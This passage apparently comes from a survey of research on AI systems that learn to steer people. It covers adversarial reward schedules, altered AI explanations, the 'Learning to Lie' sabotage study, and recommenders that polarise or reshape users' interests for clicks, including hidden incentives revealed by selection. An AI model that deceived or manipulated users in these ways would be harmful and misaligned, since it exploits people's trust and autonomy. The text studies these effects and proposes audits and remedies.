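| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for a different model of choice | 53% | 52% |

Engineering beat the rule of thumb only when the engineer had the right user model. With the wrong one, it barely beat chance.

### Training against a simulated person

Dezfouli and colleagues modelled the user with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past forward from one step to the next, rather than committing to a theory of how people choose. This "learner model" has only ten units. On each trial it takes in the person's last choice and whether it was rewarded, updates its summary, and gives a probability for each option. They trained it to assign high probabilities to the choices that 484 people had made in earlier sessions without an adversary.

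In the second stage, they froze this network and used it to simulate the participant. The selector, or adversary, was a separate network trained by reinforcement learning. Before each trial, it received the learner model's summary and predicted probabilities, the trial number and a count of the rewards already assigned to each option, then chose which options to reward. It scored a point whenever the simulated participant picked the target. Training maximised the total score over the session, so a move that had no effect on the current trial could still raise the total later. The software enforced the limit of 25 separately.

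The simulated participant was necessary because training takes far more sessions than people could play. Dezfouli and colleagues ran 324,000 simulated sessions just to select the best adversary. They tried 18 combinations of training settings and checked each at nine points during training, with 2,000 sessions per check.

When a real person played, the learner model no longer made choices and only updated its summary after each of the person's choices. The adversary used this summary to place the next rewards, so it could respond to each individual's history even though neither network was still learning. In a test on 157 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the adversary led them to make the target choice 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% in simulation.

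### Hiding the other option's rewards

Dezfouli and colleagues identified the adversary's tactics by observing it play against the learner model. It usually began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the learner had settled on the target, the adversary started to "burn" the other option's rewards by placing them on trials when the learner was unlikely to choose that option. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the learner's choices. If the learner strayed from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

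One simulated participant tended to alternate. After trying the other option and finding nothing, it usually went back to the target on the next trial. The adversary put a reward on the other option on that trial, just after the participant had left it.

A short calculation shows how much this can achieve. Let p be the probability that the person picks the other option on a given trial. The expected number of its rewards that the person finds is the sum of p over the 25 trials on which the selector placed one. Take someone who picks the other option 30 times in 100. If the rewards are placed at random, this person finds 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 of them, and the option appears to pay 25% of the time, which is the true rate. If the selector manages to place them on trials where p averages only 10%, the person finds 2.5, and the option appears to pay about 8% of the time. (The 10% is invented for the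 example.)

This case shows the difference between a selector and a neutral environment unusually clearly. A neutral schedule would scatter 25 rewards over each option without regard to what the person was about to do. The adversary has the same number of rewards for each option, commits to each placement before the person chooses, and delivers every reward the person finds, so a check of the totals and deliveries would find nothing wrong. It differs only in basing its placements on a prediction of the person's next choice, which is enough to make two options with the same number of rewards look unequal.

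The experiment had no control group playing on a random schedule. The 50% benchmark is what equal choice would give. By symmetry, a random schedule should also average about 50%, unless people prefer one side of the screen, so a control group would probably not have changed the main result. It would have shown how many people come to favour one side regardless of the schedule, which matters for any claim about individuals.

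In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) also fitted a small network to people's decisions and then optimised what people saw, but they randomly assigned participants to different explanations. In one task, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of an AI system's prediction and an explanation showing how much each feature had contributed to it. Some saw a standard explanation, while others saw one altered to make them more likely to say yes for men and no for women. Both groups saw the same predictions, but the altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally noticed nothing odd. Optimising the explanations for a benign purpose improved decisions in most of the tasks. Unlike the reward schedule, this method used false content, because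 the altered explanations misreported what had driven the prediction.

### A rule written by hand

Dan and Loewenstein had announced their task as an open competition, and its results suggest that rules based on a good hunch can do as well as the learned user model. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each paired with a single algorithm. The winner was a hand-written set of rules called RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The 262 people paired with it chose the target 69.8% of the time.

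According to *Behind RaCaS*, a post by one of the designers, the idea came from testing earlier schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. RaCaS was therefore built around a pattern people could detect. At first, every second consecutive click on the target earned a reward. Later it was every third, then every fourth and every fifth, before the intervals shortened again. Choosing the other option interrupted the pattern until the person returned to the target. RaCaS placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also due to give one, which is when someone following the pattern was least likely to switch. It left any remaining rewards for the end of the session.

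The result is nearly the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues obtained on the same task with different participants. A more useful baseline than equal choice is the RaCaS designers' best fixed schedule in the competition, which ignored everything the person did. It reached about 64% and was statistically indistinguishable from the winner among fixed schedules. So about 14 of the 20 points above equal choice required no observation of the person, and adapting to the individual added perhaps six more.

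On average, RaCaS participants found about 19 rewards in some 70 choices of the target and 6 or 7 in some 30 choices of the other option, so the target appeared to give a reward about 27% of the time and the other option about 21%. That gap is small for a two-to-one preference, even though it was wider for most of the session, before the rewards left until the end raised the other option's rate. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think regularity itself attracted people. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the attraction was predictability, a sense of control or something else, such as a dislike of ambiguity.

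The preference cost people a little money. RaCaS participants who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. Overall, people trying to earn as much as they could did no better than if they had clicked at random.

A learned user model still has an advantage, because it doesn't depend on anyone guessing correctly how people behave, and it may find weaknesses that a theorist would miss. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant sabotaged the decisions of human teams, and a version guided by a model learned from data did more damage than one guided by a hand-built cognitive model. But the comparison involved only 25 teams, 13 with the learned model and 12 with the hand-built one.

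### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same two-stage method in two other games. In one, a go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 trials, 90% call for a press. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and its target was either kind of mistake, pressing for the rare symbol or failing to press for the common one. By design, it received only the trial number and a count of the symbols it had already assigned, not the player's responses.

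People made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary spread the rare symbols over the whole session but put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. Packing them all into the last few minutes would probably have backfired, since people would have needed to stay alert only briefly.

This experiment does have a neutral baseline, but it didn't assign people to the two conditions at random, because the random-order group played first and its data also trained the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors in either condition. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some of the people the adversary affected most. An increase of about two errors in 350 trials is small, though Dezfouli and colleagues argue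 that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task.

The last experiment used a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and decides how many to give a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, with the option of returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. The learner model was built from the choices of 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

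Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The profit-maximising adversary made high repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than both the random trustee and the fairness-seeking adversary.

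The fairness-seeking adversary, tested on 155 people, produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the other two. It also had to build trust first, because a small investment leaves the investor ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. For example, an investor who hands over 4 units keeps 16, while the trustee receives 12. If the investor hands over 10, the trustee can return enough to leave each with 20. The adversary therefore made large early repayments to raise investment to a level where it could equalise the totals. The two adversaries differed only in what their training rewarded.

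### When the user model is wrong

How far do such adversaries depend on an accurate picture of the person? Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against Q-learners and another against the model of human players, then swapped them. In simulation, their shares of target choices were:

| Adversary trained against | Simulated Q-learner | Simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
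| Human play | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage against a type of learner it wasn't trained on. A Q-learner updates its estimate of an option only when it chooses that option, so an adversary can hold back the other option's rewards early on and then keep the learner preferring the target with very few rewards. Steering people required a different strategy. Nobody tested the Q-learning adversary on real people, so the 58.1% is the learner model's prediction. Still, the result agrees with Dan and Loewenstein's simulations and with the worked example in the first section, where a selector's influence shrank in proportion to the accuracy of its predictions.

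A user model can also predict ordinary behaviour well but fail on the reward sequences an adversary creates. The learner model was trained on data from people who were not facing an adversary. An adversary trained to exploit the model will create reward sequences absent from that data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. Searching for the best adversary makes the problem worse, because a candidate can score highly by exploiting a quirk of the model that people do not share. This may account for some of the drop from 76.4% in simulation to 70% in people. Dezfouli and colleagues also suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed.

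The researchers kept the network small to limit extrapolation error. As a further remedy, they proposed testing the adversary on people, retraining the user model on their responses and repeating the process, which they conjectured would often converge. A commercial platform already does something similar whenever it retrains its ranking system on fresh logs. So extrapolation error protects people much less once a selector has been through many rounds of retraining.

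Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, studied the same difficulty with text. In their game, a bot acting as a travel agent sees seven genuine reviews of a hotel and shows the player one, and the player decides whether to go. One bot always shows the best review, while another shows the best review for good hotels and the worst for bad ones. They collected 87,000 decisions from 245 people and tried to predict how players would respond to six bots, using only data from other players facing six different bots. This was harder than predicting responses to familiar bots. Adding simulated players who used simple heuristics and improved with experience raised accuracy by 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases.

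Another approach learns a strategy directly from recorded behaviour, without a separate simulated person. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that such methods can combine pieces of behaviour from different episodes into ways of influencing a partner that nobody in the recordings had used. In a cooking game, for instance, a system could learn that putting a plate next to someone may get them to start plating the food. Dezfouli and colleagues prefer a separate user model because it lets researchers see which features of human choice the adversary exploits.

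These results do not show how large the effect would be outside the laboratory. RaCaS moved people by 1.16 standard deviations, a large effect, whereas a meta-analysis cited by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. In the two-option task, the selector controls the only information people have. They cannot ask a friend or look anything up, and with a cent at stake per reward they have little reason to try. A feed is only one of many influences on a person.

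### Whether this counts as manipulation

The two-option experiment meets most tests for manipulation. The screen showed people only whether their choice had earned a reward, not which option was the target or how their past choices affected the next reward. This meets tests based on concealment. The experiment also meets Klenk's test, indifference to a person's reasons, because the adversary's objective depended only on target choices and not on whether people had grounds for them.

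Accounts of manipulation that require a faulty belief are harder to apply. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues write that RaCaS created a false estimate of reality, because people came to see two equally rewarded options as unequal. One could reply that the estimate was correct, because the other option did give rewards less often at the times a given person chose. There was also no fixed set of hidden rewards to find by changing habits, because an adaptive selector would have moved the remaining rewards.

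The reply works only if the person's belief was about their own past results. To decide what to click next, they had to assume something about how the options behaved in general, and they would naturally assume that the rewards did not depend on their own next move. That assumption was false, and the adversary's success relied on it. This case is close to the feed that shows only the five favourable reports out of ten. It is deception in the same functional sense, even though the training objective rewarded clicks and did not refer to beliefs.

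The other two games separate the accounts of manipulation further. In the go/no-go task, people made more slips because the rare symbols came when their attention was flagging. They did not need to believe anything false, so this was not deception, but concealment and indifference still apply. The fairness-seeking trustee is as indifferent to people's reasons as the profit-seeking one, and its early generosity is as calculated. It would not count as manipulative if manipulation must harm its target. On accounts based on method, both trustees manipulate, though most people would approve of only the fairness-seeking one's purpose.

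### Detecting a steered schedule

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) propose that when totals and payments look normal, an auditor could look for traces of manipulation in people's behaviour. They fitted even smaller networks, with four units, to choices in the two-option and go/no-go tasks, and examined each network's *fixed points*. A fixed point is a state that no longer changes when the same input keeps arriving. One example is the preference a person would settle into if they kept choosing the same option and it kept failing to pay.

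In the two-option task, that fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds of choosing the option, the probability rises from about 44% to 75%. A long run of failures therefore leaves people slightly inclined to switch without the adversary, but they tend to stay with it present. This fits the tactic of rewarding the target option less often, which accustoms people to unrewarded choices. In one version of the paper's abstract, George and colleagues write that adversaries reshape the entire landscape of such states. In another, they report more cautiously that responses to *missing* rewards shifted in this task, while responses to rewards did not change significantly.

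George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted the adversary, and that a person's initial fixed point predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. If susceptibility is measured as the change from that initial value, chance errors in the value will produce a negative correlation by themselves, because an initial value that is too low makes the later rise look too large.

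The proposed audit fits a small network to each user's behaviour logs and flags anyone whose fixed point drifts outside the natural range. The auditor would first have to establish that range from people in a neutral environment, which is easy in a laboratory but difficult on a platform where every user already sees selected content. An unusual reward schedule that was not designed to manipulate anyone might also move people outside the range.

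An auditor who can see the reward assignments as well as the choices could run a simpler test. Under a neutral schedule, a person who picks an option 30% of the time should find about 30% of its rewards. If thousands of users consistently find a smaller share than they should on one option, the placements depend on what those users were about to do. The auditor needs a record of the rewards that people never saw, but doesn't need a theory of the mind or a guess at the operator's intentions.

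## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Dezfouli and colleagues told their adversary which option to promote. An ordinary recommender is rewarded for engagement and given no target belief, but it may still change what its users believe or want if changed users click more. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated such a case in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender learned to show partisans articles from the other side, which they rarely clicked. Seeing these articles made the simulated users more partisan, and so more likely to click on articles from their own side later.

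Evans and Kasirzadeh call this *user tampering*. They also identified the features of a recommendation task that make it possible, and their analysis applies to far more systems than the one they simulated.

### The path through the user

Engineers who apply reinforcement learning usually describe the task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. For a news recommender, the action is the choice of an article and the reward is a click. The state must include a record of how recent recommendations have done, since without it the system could not plan ahead. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The system tries to maximise

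r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The system counts only immediate clicks when γ = 0, but as γ approaches 1, it values a click many steps from now nearly as much as an immediate one.

This description leaves out users' interests, which affect what they click next but which the system never observes. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because he noticed his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is much more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The articles people read also influence their interests.

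A *causal influence diagram* makes such dependencies visible. It is a graph with one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for its rewards and a third for everything else that matters. Arrows show what affects what, and dashed arrows show what the system can observe when it decides. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to read from the graph alone which things a system may have an incentive to observe or control. Once Evans and Kasirzadeh add the user's hidden interests as a node, the graph contains this path:

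recommendation → user's interests → clicks on later recommendations → later reward

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it can gain reward by influencing that thing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a formal test for this incentive. For a user's interests, the test compares the expected total reward under the best available policy with what it would be if those interests developed as though the system had chosen some other action, while the rest of its behaviour stayed the same. If the two differ, the incentive exists. For a single decision, a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision to the reward through the node that represents the thing being influenced.

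The path shows only that the incentive is possible. Evans and Kasirzadeh say that a system has an *instrumental goal* if, in addition, some particular change in the user would raise its expected reward. They then define user tampering in two senses:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests. A capable enough learner could then discover it.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, it acts differently from how it would act if the same training had taken place in a world where recommendations could not affect interests.

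The second definition includes a baseline, the same learner trained on users who can't be changed. Neither definition requires the system to represent anyone's interests. Using click records alone, trial and error can find a strategy that works by changing the user.

Recommendations will continue to affect people, and people's interests will continue to affect their clicks. A designer could cut the path by removing the click record from the state or by no longer rewarding engagement, but the first gives up the advantage of reinforcement learning and the second gives up the business model. Evans and Kasirzadeh concluded in 2021 that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. In a later version of the paper, they call more modestly for "significant caution" until protections exist. The later position is better supported,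 because the diagram does not show whether real people change in ways that increase the system's reward.

### Thirty political articles

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.999. There are five kinds of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

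| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each time the recommender shows a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposite side, the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises by 1% to 10% (5.5% on average), up to a maximum of 75%.

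Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender with Q-learning, the method Dan and Loewenstein used to model human choice. It works by estimating how much total reward each choice will eventually bring. Evans and Kasirzadeh used the simple version because it provably converges on the best policy, although large platforms would need the deep-learning version. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each kind of user.

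The recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, despite the low click rate. In the remaining half it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they were now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it chose articles in proportion to their original tastes. The same three phases appeared with kinds of partisan users that were absent from its training.

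The simulation's settings make it possible to work out roughly what this strategy is worth. Consider a strong-left user whom the recommender has already identified, and suppose it opens with some number of right-wing articles and shows left-wing ones from then on. With growth of 5.5% each time, the expected clicks are:

| Right-wing articles first | Chance of a click on each later left-wing article | Expected clicks out of 30 |
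|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12.0 |
| 5 | 52% | 13.6 |
| 10 | 68% | 14.7 |
| 15 | 75% | 12.8 |

Ten annoying articles raise the total by more than a fifth. The real recommender gained less because it first had to find out who the user was. If a quarter of the session goes to testing, a quarter to right-wing articles and half to left-wing ones, this user clicks about 11.6 times. With the same testing followed only by left-wing articles, the user would click about 10.9 times, so tampering adds less than one click.

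Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned strategy with random recommendations and with a baseline modelled on a *multi-armed bandit*, a method that tries several options and then favours the one that has worked best. Their baseline recommends at random for ten steps, then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. It got about as much reward as the tampering strategy. Evans and Kasirzadeh find this worrying because retraining kept producing the tampering strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good.

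The baseline also gains clicks from polarisation. Its ten random picks include about three right-wing articles, enough to raise a strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one from 40% to about 48%. By the same rough arithmetic, the baseline gets up to 11.7 clicks. The paper's definition of exploitation requires a cleaner comparison, with the same learner trained on users whose tastes stay fixed.

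### An effect written into the users

The simulation's main weakness is that Evans and Kasirzadeh programmed its users to become more polarised when shown opposing content. They based this on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. The effect works every time, even if the user ignores the article, and it never wears off. Nothing pulls users back towards the centre, and no one leaves after ten articles they dislike. The result therefore establishes that Q-learning will find and use such a vulnerability if it exists, but is not evidence that real people have it.

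Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis, gave simulated users more complicated reactions. Their opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1. Content close to a user's opinion attracts them, while distant content repels them. Users who go too long without finding anything to click on may leave, and those who stay see 500 items. Sparr trained three recommenders with deep Q-learning, each with different rewards, and tested them on the same 1,000 users along with two that involved no learning:

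| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule (sample first, then show the favourite category) | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right content | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded only for clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

The recommender rewarded for all clicks moved opinions little on average. It gathered users into clusters near the two existing peaks of opinion, which increased the average distance between them but left fewer people with extreme views. When attraction was added and unhappy users could leave, polarising people was no longer an obviously good way to earn clicks. Whether an engagement-driven learner tampers with its users therefore depends heavily on how they react, and neither simulation can establish that.

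Sparr's other two recommenders had a political aim built into their rewards, and both changed users' opinions dramatically. The polarising one showed moderate content until users were engaged, then moved on to extreme content. Most users ended near −0.8 or 0.8, but about half of the centrists left. Sparr considers the lower click rates and greater loss of users a strong argument against deploying such systems. However, the polarising recommender's click rate was one percentage point lower and its loss of users three points higher, which an operator with a political motive might accept.

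### Hidden incentives in myopic systems

A myopic recommender, trained only on immediate responses, would have no incentive to use Evans and Kasirzadeh's strategy, because showing an unpopular article loses clicks now and gains them only later. But as the first section discussed, engineers who keep whichever version performs best could bring long-term strategies back in. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that automated selection can do this.

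*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can change who uses the service, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or change what a given user clicks on. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer. But when a recommender is supposed to predict people's tastes, making those tastes easier to predict is a form of cheating.

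Krueger and colleagues distinguish several properties of incentives that people often conflate. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For instance, a classifier has an incentive to memorise the answers to its final test because this would improve its score. Engineers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

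A hidden incentive still exists, and a change in the training method can reveal it. To show this, Krueger and colleagues designed a "unit test", a tiny task with an honest way to do well and a dishonest one. The learner receives no inputs and repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average 0, so the honest prediction is 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ depends on the state of the environment. It is σ² in the hard state and 0 in the easy state, where y₁ is always 0. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the environment will be in the easy state at the next step.

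The learner loses points according to its squared errors. Suppose that σ² is 1, and add up the errors on both numbers:

| Prediction for y₂ | Expected error on y₁ | Expected error on y₂ | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always just above 0.5 | 0 (from the second step) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A worse prediction of y₂ increases the loss by 0.25 now but reduces it by 1 at the next step. Similarly, the recommender shows an unpopular article now so that the user will be easier to serve later.

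Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. It compares each prediction with the actual number and adjusts the prediction to reduce the difference, which on average moves the prediction for y₂ towards 0. This adjustment does not reward making the next step easier, so the incentive stays hidden.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune learning systems automatically. It trains many learners side by side and, after each interval, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly varying their training settings. If one learner's prediction for y₂ happens to rise above 0.5, its y₁ becomes easy to predict, its score improves and the procedure copies it. With large populations, learners often ended up making less accurate current predictions that made later ones easier. The only change was the selection among learners, since the error formula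 was the same and each learner was still myopic.

The other unit test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, and one that learns to cooperate has found the long-term incentive. Population-based training again produced long-term behaviour, even when it compared scores after every step.

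This happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to have good scores and the procedure copies them. The same correlation can mislead a single agent. With the discount factor set to 0 and no population, Q-learning settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, which shows that a myopic objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour. The result required a special starting point, including an invented memory of defecting with a bad outcome. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

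### From the unit test to a toy recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts what each user will click on, and the service puts its chosen article at the top. Users then become more interested in that type of article. User types that like what they see also visit more often.

Adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole user base.

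The designers made users grow more interested in whatever they saw, so some change was certain. A more accurate recommender would cause more change because it would show people their favourite topics more consistently. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those that had gone through population-based training changed users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This fits the idea that only fairly strong learners can benefit from the incentive to change users that this training reveals, though the pattern also depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

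Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner loses accuracy by making its environment easier, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. Because selection compares learners with one another, the first learner falls behind.

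In the unit tests, moving learners between copies of the environment reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although with small populations and very short intervals agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news service, it made no significant difference to the shift when combined with population-based training. Copies of a unit test remain interchangeable because each is always in one of two simple states. Copies of the news service start with identical users, but different recommendations change those users in different ways, so the best recommendation may be different when a learner moves to the next copy.

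Farquhar and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found two further problems. Learners eventually return to copies they have visited before, so they can still benefit from changes they made earlier. Swapping also trains each learner on more varied users. This slowed learning and reduced drift at first, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests drifted further than they did without swapping.

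### Rewarding only some of the effects

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify which ones its users should have. Farquhar and colleagues' method changes the objective so that the system gains nothing from changing users' beliefs, rather than rewarding it for producing the right ones.

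They illustrate it with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water to get the higher reward. A designer could add a penalty for pushing, but only after realising that the agent might push someone.

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward by approved routes. The agent evaluates each plan as though its actions could not change the person's position. Pushing the person then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the free path. It responds to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them.

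For a recommender, the delicate state is the user's interests. The ordinary objective scores a recommendation a by

E(clicks | a, interests as a would change them)

whereas the path-specific one uses

E(clicks | a, interests as they would have developed under a default action)

The designer has to estimate the second set of interests. Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways in Krueger's news service: simulating users who received random recommendations, assuming that each user's favourite topic grows slightly stronger at every step, and freezing interests at their starting values. They used these estimates only in the scores that decide which learners to copy. All three methods slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, without meaningful harm to accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Users' loyalty to the service changed as much as before. The researchers had left loyalty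 out of the delicate state because they considered it fair for a service to win loyalty by being good.

The drift continued, however, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, which in this simulation strengthens those interests whether or not the system is rewarded for changing them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but withstands any amount of random fumbling.

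Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be like that, since people already live among influences pulling in many directions. They also describe how the assumption could fail. If the content that someone finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them, a recommender optimised only to interest them will radicalise them anyway.

The designer also needs a correct causal diagram and some way to measure users' beliefs or interests. Beyond a single step, even a perfect experiment can't identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because that effect depends on users' interests developing under one action while everything else develops under another. A simulation can combine the two, but the result is only as reliable as its model of people. Designers who instead penalise predicted changes in users directly also need a model of how people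 change.

### Change without an incentive

A simple model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, shows how little planning it takes to change someone. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, p and q. The user's liking for the item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After each recommendation, preferences move in the direction of

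p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how easily the person changes. The new arrow is then scaled back to length 1. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

If a platform recommends one item forever, anyone who liked it even slightly at first comes to like it completely, and anyone who disliked it ends up with exactly the opposite taste. With η at 0.1, someone whose liking starts at 0.1 reaches 0.9 after 32 repetitions. A recommender trying to maximise ratings hardly has to learn anything in this model, because it can choose any item the user mildly likes and repeat it. Dean and Morgenstern consider it harder and more interesting to satisfy people without changing their tastes, and show that a suitable mixture of items can roughly do so if the catalogue is varied enough and the system knows or can learn the person's original tastes.

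This model leaves out the fact that real people get bored. In more recent simulations with different assumptions, recommenders also shift users' opinions without planning. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a recommender that matches content to each user's current opinion drives opinions to the extremes. Adding variety weakens this feedback loop but reduces engagement somewhat. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models 10,000 people who also influence one another. When each person keeps receiving the same recommendation, opinions move substantially towards what the platform recommends. The direct effect is smaller if users click less when they notice their opinions drifting, but this assumes they can notice.

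Under Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition, a recommender does not exploit tampering if it would have made the same recommendations to people with fixed tastes, even if it changes all its users as a side effect. An auditor whose only warning sign was exploitation of tampering would therefore pass this recommender, however much its users had changed.

### Recommenders closer to real ones

Commercial systems increasingly optimise for long-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service to increase later engagement and retention, both of which improved in live tests. One of these rewards favours recommendations that lead people to use the site for things beyond their established interests. Many users may welcome new interests, but the reward still encourages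 the system to change what they do on the site. So far the rewards mainly provide extra predictions for the ranking system, which is far from planning a sequence of steps for each user.

*RecoMind* (2025) explains that many companies have not switched to reinforcement learning because doing so is expensive and risky. They have a reason to switch, since models trained on immediate engagement can make feeds narrow and repetitive. RecoMind lowers the cost by using a platform's existing prediction models as simulated users. This resembles the two-stage method of Dezfouli and colleagues, and it means that a company with a good click predictor already has most of what it needs to train a selector that plans ahead.

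Other researchers deliberately build systems to shift preferences. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, work on "proactive" recommendation, in which the platform names a target item and the system finds a series of stepping stones towards it. To interest a science-fiction fan in a comedy, for example, it might recommend *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. The reward combines the chance that the user accepts each step with the increase in predicted interest in the target item:

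log P(target | history + path) − log P(target | history)

When Hou and colleagues first used reinforcement learning, every additional item raised the reward a little on average, so the system learned to produce maximum-length paths that were nearly identical for everyone. They then subtracted the average gain per step, so that only better-than-average items helped. With this change, their system outperformed earlier ones on three real datasets.

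The datasets are real, but the users are simulated by a recommender trained on past behaviour, which estimates how likely someone with a given history is to choose the target. Adding *Zootopia* to the history may raise that estimate because people who watched *Zootopia* already liked comedies. Showing *Zootopia* to a science-fiction fan would not necessarily create a taste for comedy. The formula also assumes that the user accepted every item on the path. Hou and colleagues have shown that a planner can find paths that change a recommender's prediction, but not that the paths change people.

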